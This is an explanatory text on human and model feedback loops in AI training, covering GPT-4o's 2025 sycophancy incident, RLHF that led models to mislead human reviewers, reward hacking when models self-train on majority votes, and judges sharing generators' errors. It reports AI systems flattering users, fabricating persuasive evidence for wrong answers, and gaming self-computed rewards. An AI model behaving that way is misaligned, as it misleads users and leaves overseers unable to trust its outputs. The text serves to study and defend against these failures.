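*How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (Glickman and Sharot, 2024) traces a small bias from people to a model and back. Fifty participants saw groups of 12 faces for half a second and judged whether the average expression was more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were more sad, but participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. An image classifier trained on their 5,000 answers labeled 65% of new groups "more sad".

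The bias grew because the labels were noisy. When the researchers trained the classifier on correct labels but switched 3% of them to "more sad", its bias was also 3 percentage points. When they used random labels, 53% of them "more sad", it answered "more sad" every time. As with the hospital photographs, the more common label is the best guess when nothing in the picture helps predict the answer. The participants' labels were 63% accurate, so the classifier could learn something from the pictures, and its bias fell between these extremes. More consistent labelling would have reduced the amplification even if the 3-point bias had remained.

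Fifty new participants then judged each group of faces, saw the classifier's answer and could change their own. They switched in 33% of the cases where the classifier disagreed with them. Their first answers on each trial, given before they saw the classifier's, also drifted. They said "more sad" 50% of the time before they had used the classifier and 61% of the time by the last block of trials, a rise about three quarters the size of the classifier's own bias. Participants who saw other people's answers instead of the classifier's switched in 11% of disagreements and showed no significant drift.

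A reviewer who has absorbed the model's bias in this way can no longer correct it, and would pass it on when labelling the next training set. Glickman and Sharot did not retrain the classifier on the drifted answers, so they demonstrated each step of the loop but not how the bias would develop over many rounds.

People can also become more accurate by working with a model. In another experiment, participants estimated what percentage of dots were moving to the right. Working with an algorithm that was always correct reduced their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. Working with one that guessed about 25 points too high raised their bias from 0.6 to 2.7 points, and they underestimated how much it had influenced them.

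Developers often save time by having a model suggest labels for people to correct. In *Bias in the Loop*, Beck, Eckman and colleagues (2025) tested this with 2,784 participants, who checked suggested figures for carbon dioxide emissions against tables from company reports. When participants had to supply a correction for every error they flagged, they corrected less and accepted more wrong suggestions. Bonuses for good performance had no consistent effect. Attitude to AI was the strongest predictor of performance, and people sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably.

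Experts also defer to AI, though not uniformly. In *Why do experts miss AI's errors?*, Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) gave 1,339 Greek teachers a piece of student work with an incorrect score of 5 out of 10. The work showed which answers were correct, so teachers could easily work out the fair score, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. The researchers randomly attributed the 5 to a colleague or to an AI grader.

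When the score was too harsh, teachers' own marks were 1.39 points from the fair score if they thought a colleague had given it, and 1.59 points if they thought an AI had. The paper's regression estimate of the difference is larger, at 0.30 points or 22%. When the score was too generous, teachers corrected it equally well whether they thought it came from a colleague or an AI.

Who teachers think suggested a score probably matters less than the suggestion itself. Even when they thought a colleague had set the harsh score, nearly half of the three-point error remained on average. Some of the remaining error may be ordinary disagreement about marks, since no group graded the same work without a suggested score.

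### How comparisons amplify a slight preference

*Sycophancy* is a model's tendency to affirm what a user believes even when it is false. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, derive how comparisons can produce it. Suppose a user states a false belief, and labellers compare answers that agree with it and answers that correct it. The usual reward model converts the odds that one answer beats another into a difference in reward. Idealised training then multiplies the probability of each answer by *e*<sup>β*r*</sup>, where *r* is its reward and β measures how hard training pushes for reward, and rescales the results to add up to 1. If all agreeing answers earn one reward and all corrections another, this gives:

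odds of agreeing after training = odds before × (odds that labellers prefer agreement)<sup>β</sup>

Suppose the model agrees with the false belief 20% of the time, and labellers prefer agreement in 55% of comparisons, giving odds of 55/45, or 1.22. After training, the model agrees 23% of the time with β = 1, 41% with β = 5, and 65% with β = 10. This is the odds rule again, with stronger training taking the place of more rounds. If labellers instead preferred the correction in 55% of comparisons, the same rule would reduce agreement to 3% with β = 10.

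Shapira and colleagues tested which direction is more common, using factual questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, they generated 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. The agreeing replies received the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Picking the highest-scoring of several replies made a model more sycophantic on those questions and less sycophantic on the rest.

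Comparisons therefore mostly rewarded the truth here, but they did the opposite on a large minority of questions, which an average over all questions would hide. The experiment measured reward models, not labellers, so it can't show how much of the bias came from people.

### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model in its chatbot ChatGPT, which 500 million people used each week. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

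In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, OpenAI blamed the model's sycophancy on giving too much weight to short-term feedback. Three days later it published a longer account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The GPT‑4o update combined several changes, including better use of user feedback, memory and fresher data. One change added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. Each change had looked beneficial individually, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

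Before release, OpenAI ran three relevant kinds of test:

- Offline evaluations, which score a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good. None of those used to decide on release tracked sycophancy.
- In A/B tests, which give a small share of users the new version and compare the results, users seemed to like it.
- Expert testers spent time talking to the model. Some said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone and style, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy.

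OpenAI released the update despite the testers' unease because users had responded well, a decision it later called "the wrong call". By Sunday 27 April the problem was clear. That night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The A/B test was a poor safeguard because it measured much the same thing as the new reward. OpenAI says such tests compare thumbs-up and thumbs-down feedback, among other results. If users reward flattery, a model trained on their feedback will flatter them and then do well in a test that counts that feedback, however many users take part. According to *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found that sycophantic answers increase users' trust in a model and their preference for it.

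Neither account reports a test of the update without the thumbs signal, so it is uncertain how much the signal contributed to the problem. OpenAI also says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. The expert testers did not name the problem, but they gave the only warning before release.

After the rollback, OpenAI said it would add sycophancy tests to its release process and treat behavioural problems, such as deception and unreliability, as reasons to block a release even when A/B tests look good. It also promised to give more weight to hands-on testing, add an optional trial phase for volunteers, and announce even subtle updates. It planned to give long-term satisfaction more weight when using user feedback in training.

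### Do models learn to mislead reviewers?

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested people who were trying to verify a model's output, unlike most users who click thumbs-up. They paid 35 experienced readers to judge the model's answers to questions about long passages, and 10 students with programming experience to judge its Python programs. Reviewers had three minutes per answer or ten per program, and earned more for correct verdicts. For each task, they judged outputs for 250 questions from before and after RLHF, without knowing which version they were seeing.

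The reading task used two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on general comparisons from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on chatbot answers. In the programming task, a program earned the reward by passing the two easiest tests, which imitated the simple checks that reviewers tended to write.

| Task and reward | Rise in approval (points) | Reviewers' error rate, before → after | Wrong outputs approved (ψ), before → after |
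|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, task-specific reward | 6.0 | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, general reward | 9.4 | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming | 14.3 | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely changed. The reviewers' error rate of 58.5% is worse than a coin toss. If about half the answers were right, that rate implies a Youden's index of about −0.17, so training on these reviewers' verdicts would push the model towards wrong answers. The trained models fabricated more plausible evidence and argued more consistently for wrong answers. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test the reviewers wrote.

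A later replication by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, changes what this experiment shows. They inspected the code and found that it cut the passages so short during training that 86% to 88% of the examples lacked the information needed to answer. The reward model received no passage. The generator therefore could not learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments only on how good they sounded.

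They reran the reading task with the general reward, full passages, a newer base model and step-by-step reasoning. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, compared with a slight fall from 52% to 50% in the original. When they withheld the missing text again but kept their other changes, accuracy stayed near chance, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Chandna and colleagues found that the original code also cut off about a third of the programming prompts, but they did not retrain the programming model or repeat the human study. They accept that optimising for human feedback can create an incentive to mislead. The original study's first author told them that human judges in earlier work had not seen the whole story either, but Chandna and colleagues point out that those judges had other help.

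The original result is still good evidence that people can approve more wrong answers after a model trains on persuasiveness alone, but it is weak evidence that ordinary RLHF has this effect. The replication is also one of the better results for human comparisons, because a reward model trained on them raised accuracy by 23 points once it could see the passage.

### When outputs grow faster than reviewers

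Even good reviewers can't catch errors in outputs they don't read. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose chief technology officer had asked them to double their output with AI. Developers propose code changes in pull requests, which colleagues normally review before accepting. By April 2026, the company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but had only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

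The share of pull requests reviewed by a person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share with a written comment from a reviewer fell from 39% to 21%. About half were approved without comment throughout. The share that received automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. The total number of pull requests tripled, so people still reviewed more code than before, but the number that no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold.

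Quality showed no sign of a sudden drop. The share of pull requests that reversed earlier changes fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. Reviewers also kept scrutinizing AI-written code, which received about 9% more human comments than comparable changes and took about 20% longer to get through review. But He and colleagues warn that these measures miss many defects and problems that emerge slowly.

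This company was not retraining a model on the code, but in a training loop the same shortage of review would let more errors into the data. Suppose a reviewer keeps 95% of correct outputs (φ = 0.95) and 20% of wrong ones (ψ = 0.20), and unreviewed outputs also enter the training data. At 89% coverage, 29% of wrong outputs and 96% of correct ones get through, which multiplies the odds of error by 0.30. At 68% coverage the multiplier rises to 0.47, even though the reviewers are just as accurate. If the developer trains only on reviewed outputs, the multiplier stays at 0.21 whatever the coverage, but the dataset is smaller. That is usually the better choice, provided that the developer picks the outputs to review at random, so that reviewers don't just clear the easy ones first.

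He and colleagues recommend setting targets for how much is reviewed and how closely, alongside targets for output, and deciding in advance what may skip human review.

### Designing the review

Reviewers should record their own judgement before they see the model's answer. If the output is too long for that, they can list the facts a good answer must contain. This keeps the model's answer from influencing that judgement, but reviewers' later judgements can still drift toward the model's, as happened to Glickman and Sharot's participants even though they always answered first. Some reviewers should therefore work without seeing the model's answers, so that the developer can compare the two groups. A warning also helps. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* reports that people who had been told the AI could be wrong absorbed less of its bias, and that 93% of them noticed errors, compared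 with 81.6% of those who were not told.

Rejecting an output should take no more effort than accepting it. Given the result from Beck and colleagues, the obvious way to do this is to let one person flag an error with a click and have someone else correct it.

Goulas and colleagues planted errors as an experiment, but a developer can also mix them into ordinary work to estimate each reviewer's ψ. Adding known correct outputs lets the developer estimate φ as well, and both sets can be removed before training. The planted errors should come from the current generator and include both harsh and lenient ones, since the teachers missed more when the AI was harsh. Fifty planted errors are too few for a precise estimate, since a reviewer who misses 10 of them could have a ψ between about 11% and 33%.

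Several reviewers can do much better than one if their mistakes are independent. The table assumes that 30% of the outputs are wrong before review and that every reviewer has the rates used above. The last row assumes that the expert is always right.

| Arrangement | Correct outputs kept (φ) | Wrong outputs kept (ψ) | Wrong among kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| One reviewer | 95% | 20% | 8.3% |
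| Three reviewers, majority decides | 99.3% | 10.4% | 4.3% |
| Three reviewers, all must accept | 85.7% | 0.8% | 0.4% |
| Three reviewers, an expert settles splits | 99.99% | 0.8% | 0.3% |

If all three reviewers make the same mistakes, every row falls back to 8.3%. Beck and colleagues note that agreement between people who saw the same suggested label can therefore overstate quality. Reviewers should work separately. The person who wrote a prompt also should not judge the answers to it. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that this second step would reduce sycophancy, because people who hold a false belief may favour answers that share it, but they have not tested this.

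People seem to notice different things when they have room to comment. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) examined reviews of scientific papers and found that two human reviewers raised the same criticism of the same part of a paper only 3.4% of the time. This suggests that any one reviewer leaves out a lot, which is a good reason to use several.

In the last row of the table, the expert sees about 24% of the outputs. Requiring all three reviewers to accept an output gives data that is almost as clean, so the expert mainly recovers correct outputs that a reviewer wrongly rejected. These are likely to be the difficult or unusual outputs, whose loss would harm the loop most. The expert should also see a random sample of the outputs on which everyone agreed, because a shared misconception causes no disagreement. Cases where people's judgments conflict with the metrics deserve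 the same attention. OpenAI faced such a conflict before it released the GPT-4o update, and a few more days with the uneasy testers might have been enough to identify the problem.

Finally, reviewers need a way to check facts. In the study by Wen and colleagues, readers had three minutes for passages of about 5,000 tokens and used all three. More time, or a link from each claim to the sentence that supports it, would let them test an argument against the passage instead of judging how well it reads. The programmers could run the code, but they relied on a few simple tests of their own, which wrong programs passed. A large set of generated tests would have helped them more than another ten minutes.

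## Let models check models: agreement, judges and shared errors

A model can review all the outputs that people have no time to read. A second model can serve as an external check if it has information that the generator lacks. A generator that judges its own work has no extra information, but its judgements can still improve its answers, at least for a while.

### When checking is easier than answering

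In the number game Countdown, a player combines given numbers to reach a target. Reaching 67 from 6, 7 and 25 requires some searching, but checking that 6 × 7 + 25 = 67 takes one line of arithmetic. A model that can do the arithmetic but often fails at the search can therefore recognise its own successes. Researchers call this difference the *generation-verification gap*. One measure of it is the accuracy of the outputs that pass the model's own check minus the accuracy of all its outputs. If 60% of outputs are correct, and the model keeps 90% of the correct ones and 60% of the wrong ones, the kept outputs are 54/(54 + 24), or 69%, accurate, so the gap is 9 percentage points. By the odds rule, the gap is positive whenever ψ is below φ.

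He, Zuo and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?*, trained small Qwen3 models on 4,000 Countdown puzzles, rewarding each model according to its own verdict on its answers. After about 200 steps the verdicts became less accurate, apparently because the model had begun to exploit them. Their accuracy then recovered, and the share of puzzles the model actually solved kept rising. A version that already followed instructions well improved from just over 60% to more than 80% on new puzzles. It learned with either of two wordings of the checking prompt, while the base model learned with only one.

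The gap between checking and answering can also be close to zero. A model that gets the year of a treaty wrong will probably approve the same wrong year, because checking it takes the same knowledge as answering. Self-checking can be nearly as unreliable in olympiad mathematics, where Qwen3-4B kept 88% of its own wrong answers on OlympiadBench.

### Majority-vote training

A majority vote uses the model's judgement without asking for a verdict. Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, built a training loop on it:

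1. Take 16 questions without their answers, and have the current model write 32 solutions to each.
2. Extract the final answers and group the ones that match.
3. Treat the most common answer to each question as correct.
4. Give a solution a reward of 1 if it reaches that answer and 0 if it does not.
5. Update the model so that rewarded solutions become more likely, then repeat with new questions.

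Voting works when correct attempts agree and wrong attempts are spread over many different answers. Suppose the model answers a question correctly 40% of the time and gives each of six wrong answers 10% of the time. The correct answer will almost always win the vote, and training will raise the success rate above 40%. But if the model gives the correct answer 30% of the time and one particular wrong answer 60% of the time, the wrong answer will almost always win. For any one question, the vote is therefore either a perfect check (φ = 1, ψ = 0) or a check that rejects every correct solution.

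He and colleagues prove that, on a single question, each full optimisation against the vote multiplies the odds of the majority answer by a constant greater than 1. With a constant of 2, an answer that starts at 40% reaches 96% after five such steps, whether it is right or wrong. The proof assumes that the majority answer never changes and that every update makes it more likely. Real updates stop short of full optimisation, but the pattern seems to hold. He and colleagues trained a model separately on each of 25 mathematics problems, rewarding confidence instead of agreement. The model's preferred answer changed between right and wrong on only three problems. On the other 22, training strengthened its initial preference.

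This process, called *sharpening*, can still raise scores on new problems. Shafayat and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model, on three sets of problems and tested it on separate competition questions. On two of the sets, training on answers chosen by vote essentially matched the best result from training on true answers. At its peak, training on voted answers roughly doubled the base model's accuracy.

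The third set, DAPO, contains 17,398 problems, most of them from a website that prepares students for competitions. The two methods improved at a similar rate there too at first. The voting run peaked after about 400 to 600 steps, at roughly 75% of the accuracy that the run trained on true answers eventually reached. Its accuracy then fell sharply, while the other run kept improving.

### One answer to every question

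As accuracy on the test questions fell, the reward for agreement suddenly rose. Shafayat and colleagues looked at the outputs and found strings of nearly random text, followed by almost the same final answer whatever the question. Because the reward came from a vote among the model's own answers, giving the same answer every time earned the maximum reward.

Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026) give a clearer example in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* They trained Qwen2.5-3B on science problems with a majority-vote reward. At step 846, on a problem about preparing a sugar solution of a given concentration, the model correctly calculated that it needed 68.4 grams of sucrose, then gave its final answer as 0. On another problem, about the maximum speed of a wheel, it derived the correct formula and again answered 0. Both solutions earned full reward because all the model's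 attempts gave the same answer, 0. The loop had corrupted the final answers while the working still contained the correct results.

Using Qwen3-1.7B-Base and the DAPO problems, He et al. tracked this rise and fall for five rewards that a model can compute from its own outputs. Four of them measure confidence, and they fail in different ways.

| Reward | What earns a high score | How training fails |
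|---|---|---|
| Majority vote | Agreeing with the most common answer | Gradual decline |
| Self-certainty | Next-token probabilities far from an even spread | Gradual decline |
| Probability | A high probability for the whole solution | Answers become too short |
| Entropy per token, or averaged log-probability (two rewards) | Low average uncertainty per token | Text becomes repetitive |

The third failure occurs because a solution's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. If the model gives each token a probability of 0.9, a solution of 10 tokens has a probability of 0.35 and one of 20 tokens has 0.12, so the model scores higher by stopping early. Averaging over tokens removes that incentive but creates an incentive to repeat phrases the model can easily predict, since they improve the average.

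Tuning the settings delayed the collapse but didn't prevent it. With the most stable settings He and colleagues found, it came after about 1,000 steps, or four passes through the problems. The outcome also depended heavily on the starting model. Under majority voting, a Llama base model failed by step 40 and a Qwen base model by step 200, while reward accuracy stayed above 80% throughout for a Qwen model already fine-tuned on reasoning.

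Rahman and colleagues found a similar divide. Only Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, which had been trained on a trillion extra tokens of mathematical text, improved with voting. Self-certainty led to collapse in every setting they tried. They made voting work for Llama-3.2-3B by first fine-tuning it on worked reasoning for 43,500 problems, and it worked better still after further pre-training on mathematics. Fine-tuning on the same problems with only the final solutions did not help. In both studies, the model's training before the loop largely determined how long it could learn from itself.

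Training on small sets of questions is safer. He and colleagues ran 600 steps of training with voting on subsets of DAPO. Training stayed stable with 32 or 128 problems but led to reward hacking with 512 or more. With few problems, the model seems to memorise the answers without changing its general behaviour much.

They then picked 32 problems on which the model's majority answer was almost always wrong. After 100 steps, none of the majority answers was correct, so training was rewarding only wrong answers. Even so, the model improved on two sets of competition problems it had not trained on.

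### Why wrong votes can cancel

Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026), in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, offer an explanation for gains like these. In each training step, the algorithm calculates a change to the model's weights for every question in the batch, then applies the sum. In the Qwen3 models they measured, a question's own contribution caused less than 0.4% of the change in the model's output on that question. The rest came from other questions in the batch. A wrong vote therefore does little harm to its own question, but wrong votes matter if many of them push the weights in the same direction. Wilson and colleagues call this *error coherence*.

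Each question's contribution can be drawn as an arrow. The cosine of the angle between two arrows is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. If *B* arrows all have length 1, and the average cosine between pairs is ρ, their sum has length

√(*B* × [1 + (*B* − 1)ρ])

At the start of true-answer training, Wilson and colleagues measured an average cosine of about 0.02 on questions with a correct majority. Even at this low average, 256 contributions of length 1 have a sum about 40 long, compared with 16 if they shared no direction. Suppose that a fifth of the votes are wrong and that each wrong vote adds an error, also of length 1, perpendicular to the correct update. If the 51 errors share no direction, their sum is only about 7 long and turns the update by about 10 degrees. In a batch ten times as large, the errors would turn it by less than 4 degrees.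 If the errors were as coherent as the correct contributions, their sum would stay at about a fifth of the correct update or more, however large the batch.

Wilson and colleagues scored the same set of responses from Qwen3-1.7B-Base in several ways to separate the number of errors from their coherence. Some versions flipped the true reward for a random share of responses. Others flipped the same share based on length, marking the longest correct responses wrong and the shortest wrong ones correct. The last column estimates how closely the resulting update would match the update from true answers in a very large batch.

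| Source of the reward | Rewards that are wrong | Cosine with the true-answer update |
|---|---|---|
| Random flips | 10% | 1.00 |
| Random flips | 20% | 1.01 |
| Flips by length | 10% | 0.77 |
| Flips by length | 20% | 0.29 |
| Flips by length | 31% | −0.13 |
| Majority vote | 7.5% | 1.00 |
| Agreement with one randomly chosen response | 19% | 0.96 |

When 20% of the rewards are wrong, random flips shorten the update but leave its direction intact. The same number of flips made by a shared rule destroys most of the update, and if that rule flipped 31% of the rewards, training would move the model away from the truth. Majority voting behaved like the random flips, with an estimated cosine between 0.997 and 1.013 across five Qwen and Llama models. (An estimate can exceed 1, although a true cosine cannot.)

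This also explains how training on votes can improve the model even on questions where the vote is wrong. In the first batch for Qwen3-4B-Base, the majority answer was wrong on 76 questions, but the update from all the votes together still made correct answers more likely on 82% of them. On a separate set of hard problems, the majority answer was initially wrong on 66, and after 20 steps it was correct on 13 of these. Resampling from the unchanged model would have corrected only about a third as many.

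Rahman and colleagues found similar tolerance with a harsher kind of error. They replaced some true answers with the model's own most frequent wrong answer, which is what a failed vote would produce. Replacing up to 30% made little difference in most settings. Qwen models still improved on mathematics and science with 70% replaced, but Llama models deteriorated at 50%.

Training with true answers still produced the better model. Wilson and colleagues took the majority of 64 answers from each model on MATH-500, a standard set of math problems. That majority was correct on 74.7% of problems before training, 77.2% after 20 steps of training with voting, and 84.5% after 20 steps with true answers. The gap was much smaller for single answers, where accuracy rose by 23.7 percentage points with voting and 26.2 with true answers. Voting mostly taught the model to give on its first attempt the answer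 its majority would have chosen.

The training runs also covered only one model and were short. Each used 5,120 questions (20 steps of 256), while Shafayat's voting run had used about 6,400 by the start of its peak. The comparison is loose because the models and settings differ, but it suggests that Wilson's runs may have stopped before the dangerous stage. They did show two signs of trouble: the errors from successive steps added up slightly faster than independent errors would, and the voting run's outputs became much more random after step 15, a change that Wilson and colleagues did not analyse.

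The two sets of results are compatible if errors become more coherent during training. At the start, the model makes a different mistake on each question, and the mistakes largely cancel. A model that answers 0 to everything makes the same mistake on every question, so a larger batch cannot cancel it. Wilson and colleagues recommend using fresh and varied questions, because errors can accumulate when questions repeat. They also recommend taking the votes from the current model, because votes from a frozen copy of the starting model were nearly as accurate but delivered much less of the correct update.

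### Filtering by confidence

Voting needs final answers that a program can compare, but a model's confidence can be scored for any text. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) proves that errors grow exponentially when models train repeatedly on model outputs without enough real data. It also shows that, under the conditions of its analysis, errors stay bounded if each model discards outputs according to its internal confidence, with no outside validation. This holds even if all the training data is synthetic and each round has a limited number of samples. The paper extends the framework to language models.

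This is a strong result against the view that only outside data can prevent collapse. But collapse here means a progressive decline in performance, and a model can avoid that while keeping every misconception it started with. Any confidence filter also depends on the model being more confident when it is right. If the model is 99% sure of a wrong rounding rule and 70% sure of a correct but unusual method, the filter keeps the wrong rule and may discard the method.

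A model's confidence can also become less reliable as a loop runs. In *Temperature, Not Knowledge*, Qwen3-1.7B answered 3,000 factual questions and trained on its own answers for five rounds, with no check. Its accuracy on 600 separate multiple-choice questions barely changed, from 57.3% to 56.7%. But on the fifth of those questions where it was most confident, accuracy fell from 86.7% to 80.0%, so a filter that kept only those answers would have let through a larger share of errors after training. The model became even more overconfident when it trained each round on only the more confident half of its answers, though this test was run only once.

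Part of this problem is avoidable. If a model trains on exact samples from its own distribution, the expected change in its weights is zero, so self-training need not make it more confident. Most of the extra confidence came from training on each answer twice, and the rest came from a sampling setting that left out unlikely tokens. In a single run without either, the model's uncertainty about its own answers stayed level. An unchecked loop of this kind would, on average, neither harm the model nor improve it.

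### When two models make the same mistake

A second model can catch the generator's habitual errors if it does not share them, but models share many errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim et al., 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. On a four-option test, two models that picked wrong options at random would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when they came from different companies and had different designs.

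Goel and colleagues (2025) reached a similar conclusion in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*. They found that models' mistakes become more alike as the models become more capable. Models acting as judges also gave higher scores to models that resembled them.

Suppose, for example, that a generator gets 30% of four-option questions wrong. A judge filters its answers by answering each question itself and accepting the generator's answer only if the two match. In the second row, the judge is wrong on half of the questions that the generator misses, and when both are wrong, they pick the same option 60% of the time. In the other rows, the two models' mistakes are independent.

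| Judge | Correct outputs kept (φ) | Wrong outputs kept (ψ) | Wrong among kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% accurate, independent mistakes | 80% | 6.7% | 3.4% |
| 80% accurate, shared mistakes | 93% | 30% | 12.2% |
| 65% accurate, independent mistakes | 65% | 11.7% | 7.1% |

The weaker judge gives cleaner data than the stronger one because it doesn't share the generator's mistakes, though it keeps only 49% of the outputs instead of 74%. A developer who picks the judge with the highest benchmark score could easily choose the wrong one, as Llama-3's poor selection of summaries also suggests.

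Judges can also have the same preference on every question, even if they know the answers. Wilson and colleagues tested a publicly available reward model and found that its update had a cosine of 0.98 with the true-answer update. The deviation is small for one step, but it doesn't average out because it has the same direction on every question. A reward for length alone had a cosine of −0.42. If a judge mildly prefers long or confident answers, a generator can learn that preference by training against it for thousands of steps.

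### Training a verifier: DeepSeekMath-V2

Most judges are general-purpose models not trained to judge. *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement* (2026) argues that such judges limit self-improvement. Loops stall when the verifier's scores rise but accuracy does not, or when its comments are too general to act on. The paper's method trains the verifier to catch the generator's own errors. A generator trained with this verifier in the loop gave more accurate first answers, and it kept part of the gain when it later worked without the verifier.

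DeepSeekMath-V2, which DeepSeek released in November 2025, uses a trained verifier to check mathematical proofs written in ordinary language. Such proofs have no final answer to compare with a key, and Lean can check them only after they are translated into its formal language. The system has three parts.

The *verifier* reads a problem and a proof, lists the faults it finds and gives a score of 0, 0.5 or 1. Mathematicians scored a sample of model-written proofs on the same scale, and training rewards the verifier for scores close to theirs.

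With that reward alone, the verifier could be rewarded for a correct score even if it invented the faults in its report. A *meta-verifier* therefore reads the report and judges whether the faults are real and justify the score. The meta-verifier also learns from expert labels, and its judgement becomes part of the verifier's reward.

The *generator* writes a proof and an assessment of it. Its reward depends on the quality of the proof and the accuracy of the assessment, so reporting a flaw in the proof earns a higher reward than denying it.

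As the generator improves, its faults become harder to spot and the old labels become less useful. DeepSeek therefore runs the verifier many times on each new proof and has the meta-verifier check every reported fault. If the meta-verifier confirms enough of the reports that give the lowest score, the proof gets that score. If it confirms none of the reported faults, the proof counts as correct. DeepSeek discards unclear cases or sends them to experts. In the last two rounds of training, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

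Checking each reported flaw with a meta-verifier makes it practical to read each proof many times. Suppose one reading has a 30% chance of finding a real flaw and a 5% chance of reporting a false one in a sound proof. Eight independent readings would have a 94% chance of finding the real flaw, but they would also report flaws in 34% of sound proofs. If the meta-verifier confirms 90% of real flaws and 10% of false ones, and one confirmed report is enough to reject a proof, these figures become 92% and 4%.

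The readings aren't really independent, though, because one model produces them all. If it never detects a certain kind of gap, eight readings will miss the gap just as one would, and the meta-verifier examines only the faults that the verifier reports. Proofs with such gaps would then enter the next round labelled as correct. DeepSeekMath-V2 scored 118 out of 120 on the 2024 Putnam, a difficult university mathematics competition, with many attempts and checks per problem, so its verifier must have worked well on competition problems. Research proofs could need fresh expert labels for longer, because fewer people know what a typical mistake in them looks like.

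### Tests for a model that checks

A developer can test a candidate judge before any training depends on it. Only the third of these tests works without trusted answers.

1. Have the judge score a labelled sample of the generator's outputs, and calculate φ and ψ separately for each type of question. An average can hide a subject in which the judge approves nearly everything.
2. Give the generator and the judge the same 1,000 questions and count the ones that both get wrong. With error rates of 30% and 20%, independent mistakes would overlap on about 60 questions. The judge with shared mistakes in the example above would overlap on 150. Then count how often the two give the same wrong answer.
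3. Submit one fixed answer, such as 0, to 100 unrelated questions. A judge that accepts it more than occasionally is open to the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw. A majority vote fails this test by design, because it accepts any answer on which all the attempts agree.
4. Rewrite some wrong answers to be longer, more confident or more neatly formatted, without correcting them. If the judge accepts more of them, its errors have a shared direction.
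5. Train the generator briefly against the judge and repeat the first test on the new outputs. If ψ has risen, the generator has already begun to find the judge's weak points.

When a question has a short answer, the judge should also solve it before seeing the generator's solution, for the same reason that human reviewers should record their own view first.

Agreement between the two models can badly mislead a developer who has no trusted answers. In the example above, the independent judge with 80% accuracy agrees with the generator on 58% of questions, and 3.4% of the answers they agree on are wrong. The judge that shares the generator's mistakes agrees on 74%, and 12.2% of those answers are wrong. The higher agreement comes partly from the errors that the judge was supposed to catch. Testing on 200 questions with trusted answers would usually be enough to tell the judges apart, since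 the generator and judge would be expected to both fail about 12 questions with the independent judge and 30 with the other.

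## Run the loop for many rounds: thresholds, warning signs and stopping

Testing a check on a few hundred questions can show whether it removes errors now, but not how the loop will perform after forty rounds. A fault too small to matter in one round skews the results in the same direction every round, so its effects can accumulate, and the generator keeps changing.

### Why repeated filtering ends at the check's own estimate

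Yi and colleagues reduced the problem of learning a straight-line relationship to estimating an average, and found that the loop ends at the check's estimate. Suppose the average adult height in some country is 170 cm, with a standard deviation of 10 cm. A generator that learned from a small, unlucky sample puts the average at 160 cm. In each round it produces a very large number of heights, a check throws out those below 160 cm or above 190 cm, and the average of the rest becomes the generator's new estimate. The check's range includes the true average, but its midpoint is 175 cm.

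| Round | Generator's average (cm) | Error (cm) | Outputs the check accepts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 160.0 | 10.0 | 50% |
| 1 | 167.9 | 2.1 | 77% |
| 2 | 171.2 | 1.2 | 84% |
| 3 | 172.9 | 2.9 | 86% |
| 4 | 173.9 | 3.9 | 86% |
| 5 | 174.4 | 4.4 | 87% |
| Limit | 175.0 | 5.0 | 87% |

When the generator's average is too low for the check, most of the rejected heights are low ones, so the average of the rest moves up. It stops moving at 175 cm, where the check removes as much from one side as from the other. In terms of gain:

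next distance from the midpoint ≤ gain × present distance from the midpoint

The gain is the variance of a standard bell curve cut off on each side at half the width of the accepted range. Here that half-width is 1.5 standard deviations, so the gain is 0.55. Yi and colleagues prove that the gain is below 1 for any range with two ends. The loop therefore always brings the estimate closer to 175 cm, which is not the true value. The acceptance rate gives no warning of this, because it keeps rising while the estimate passes the true value and moves away from it.

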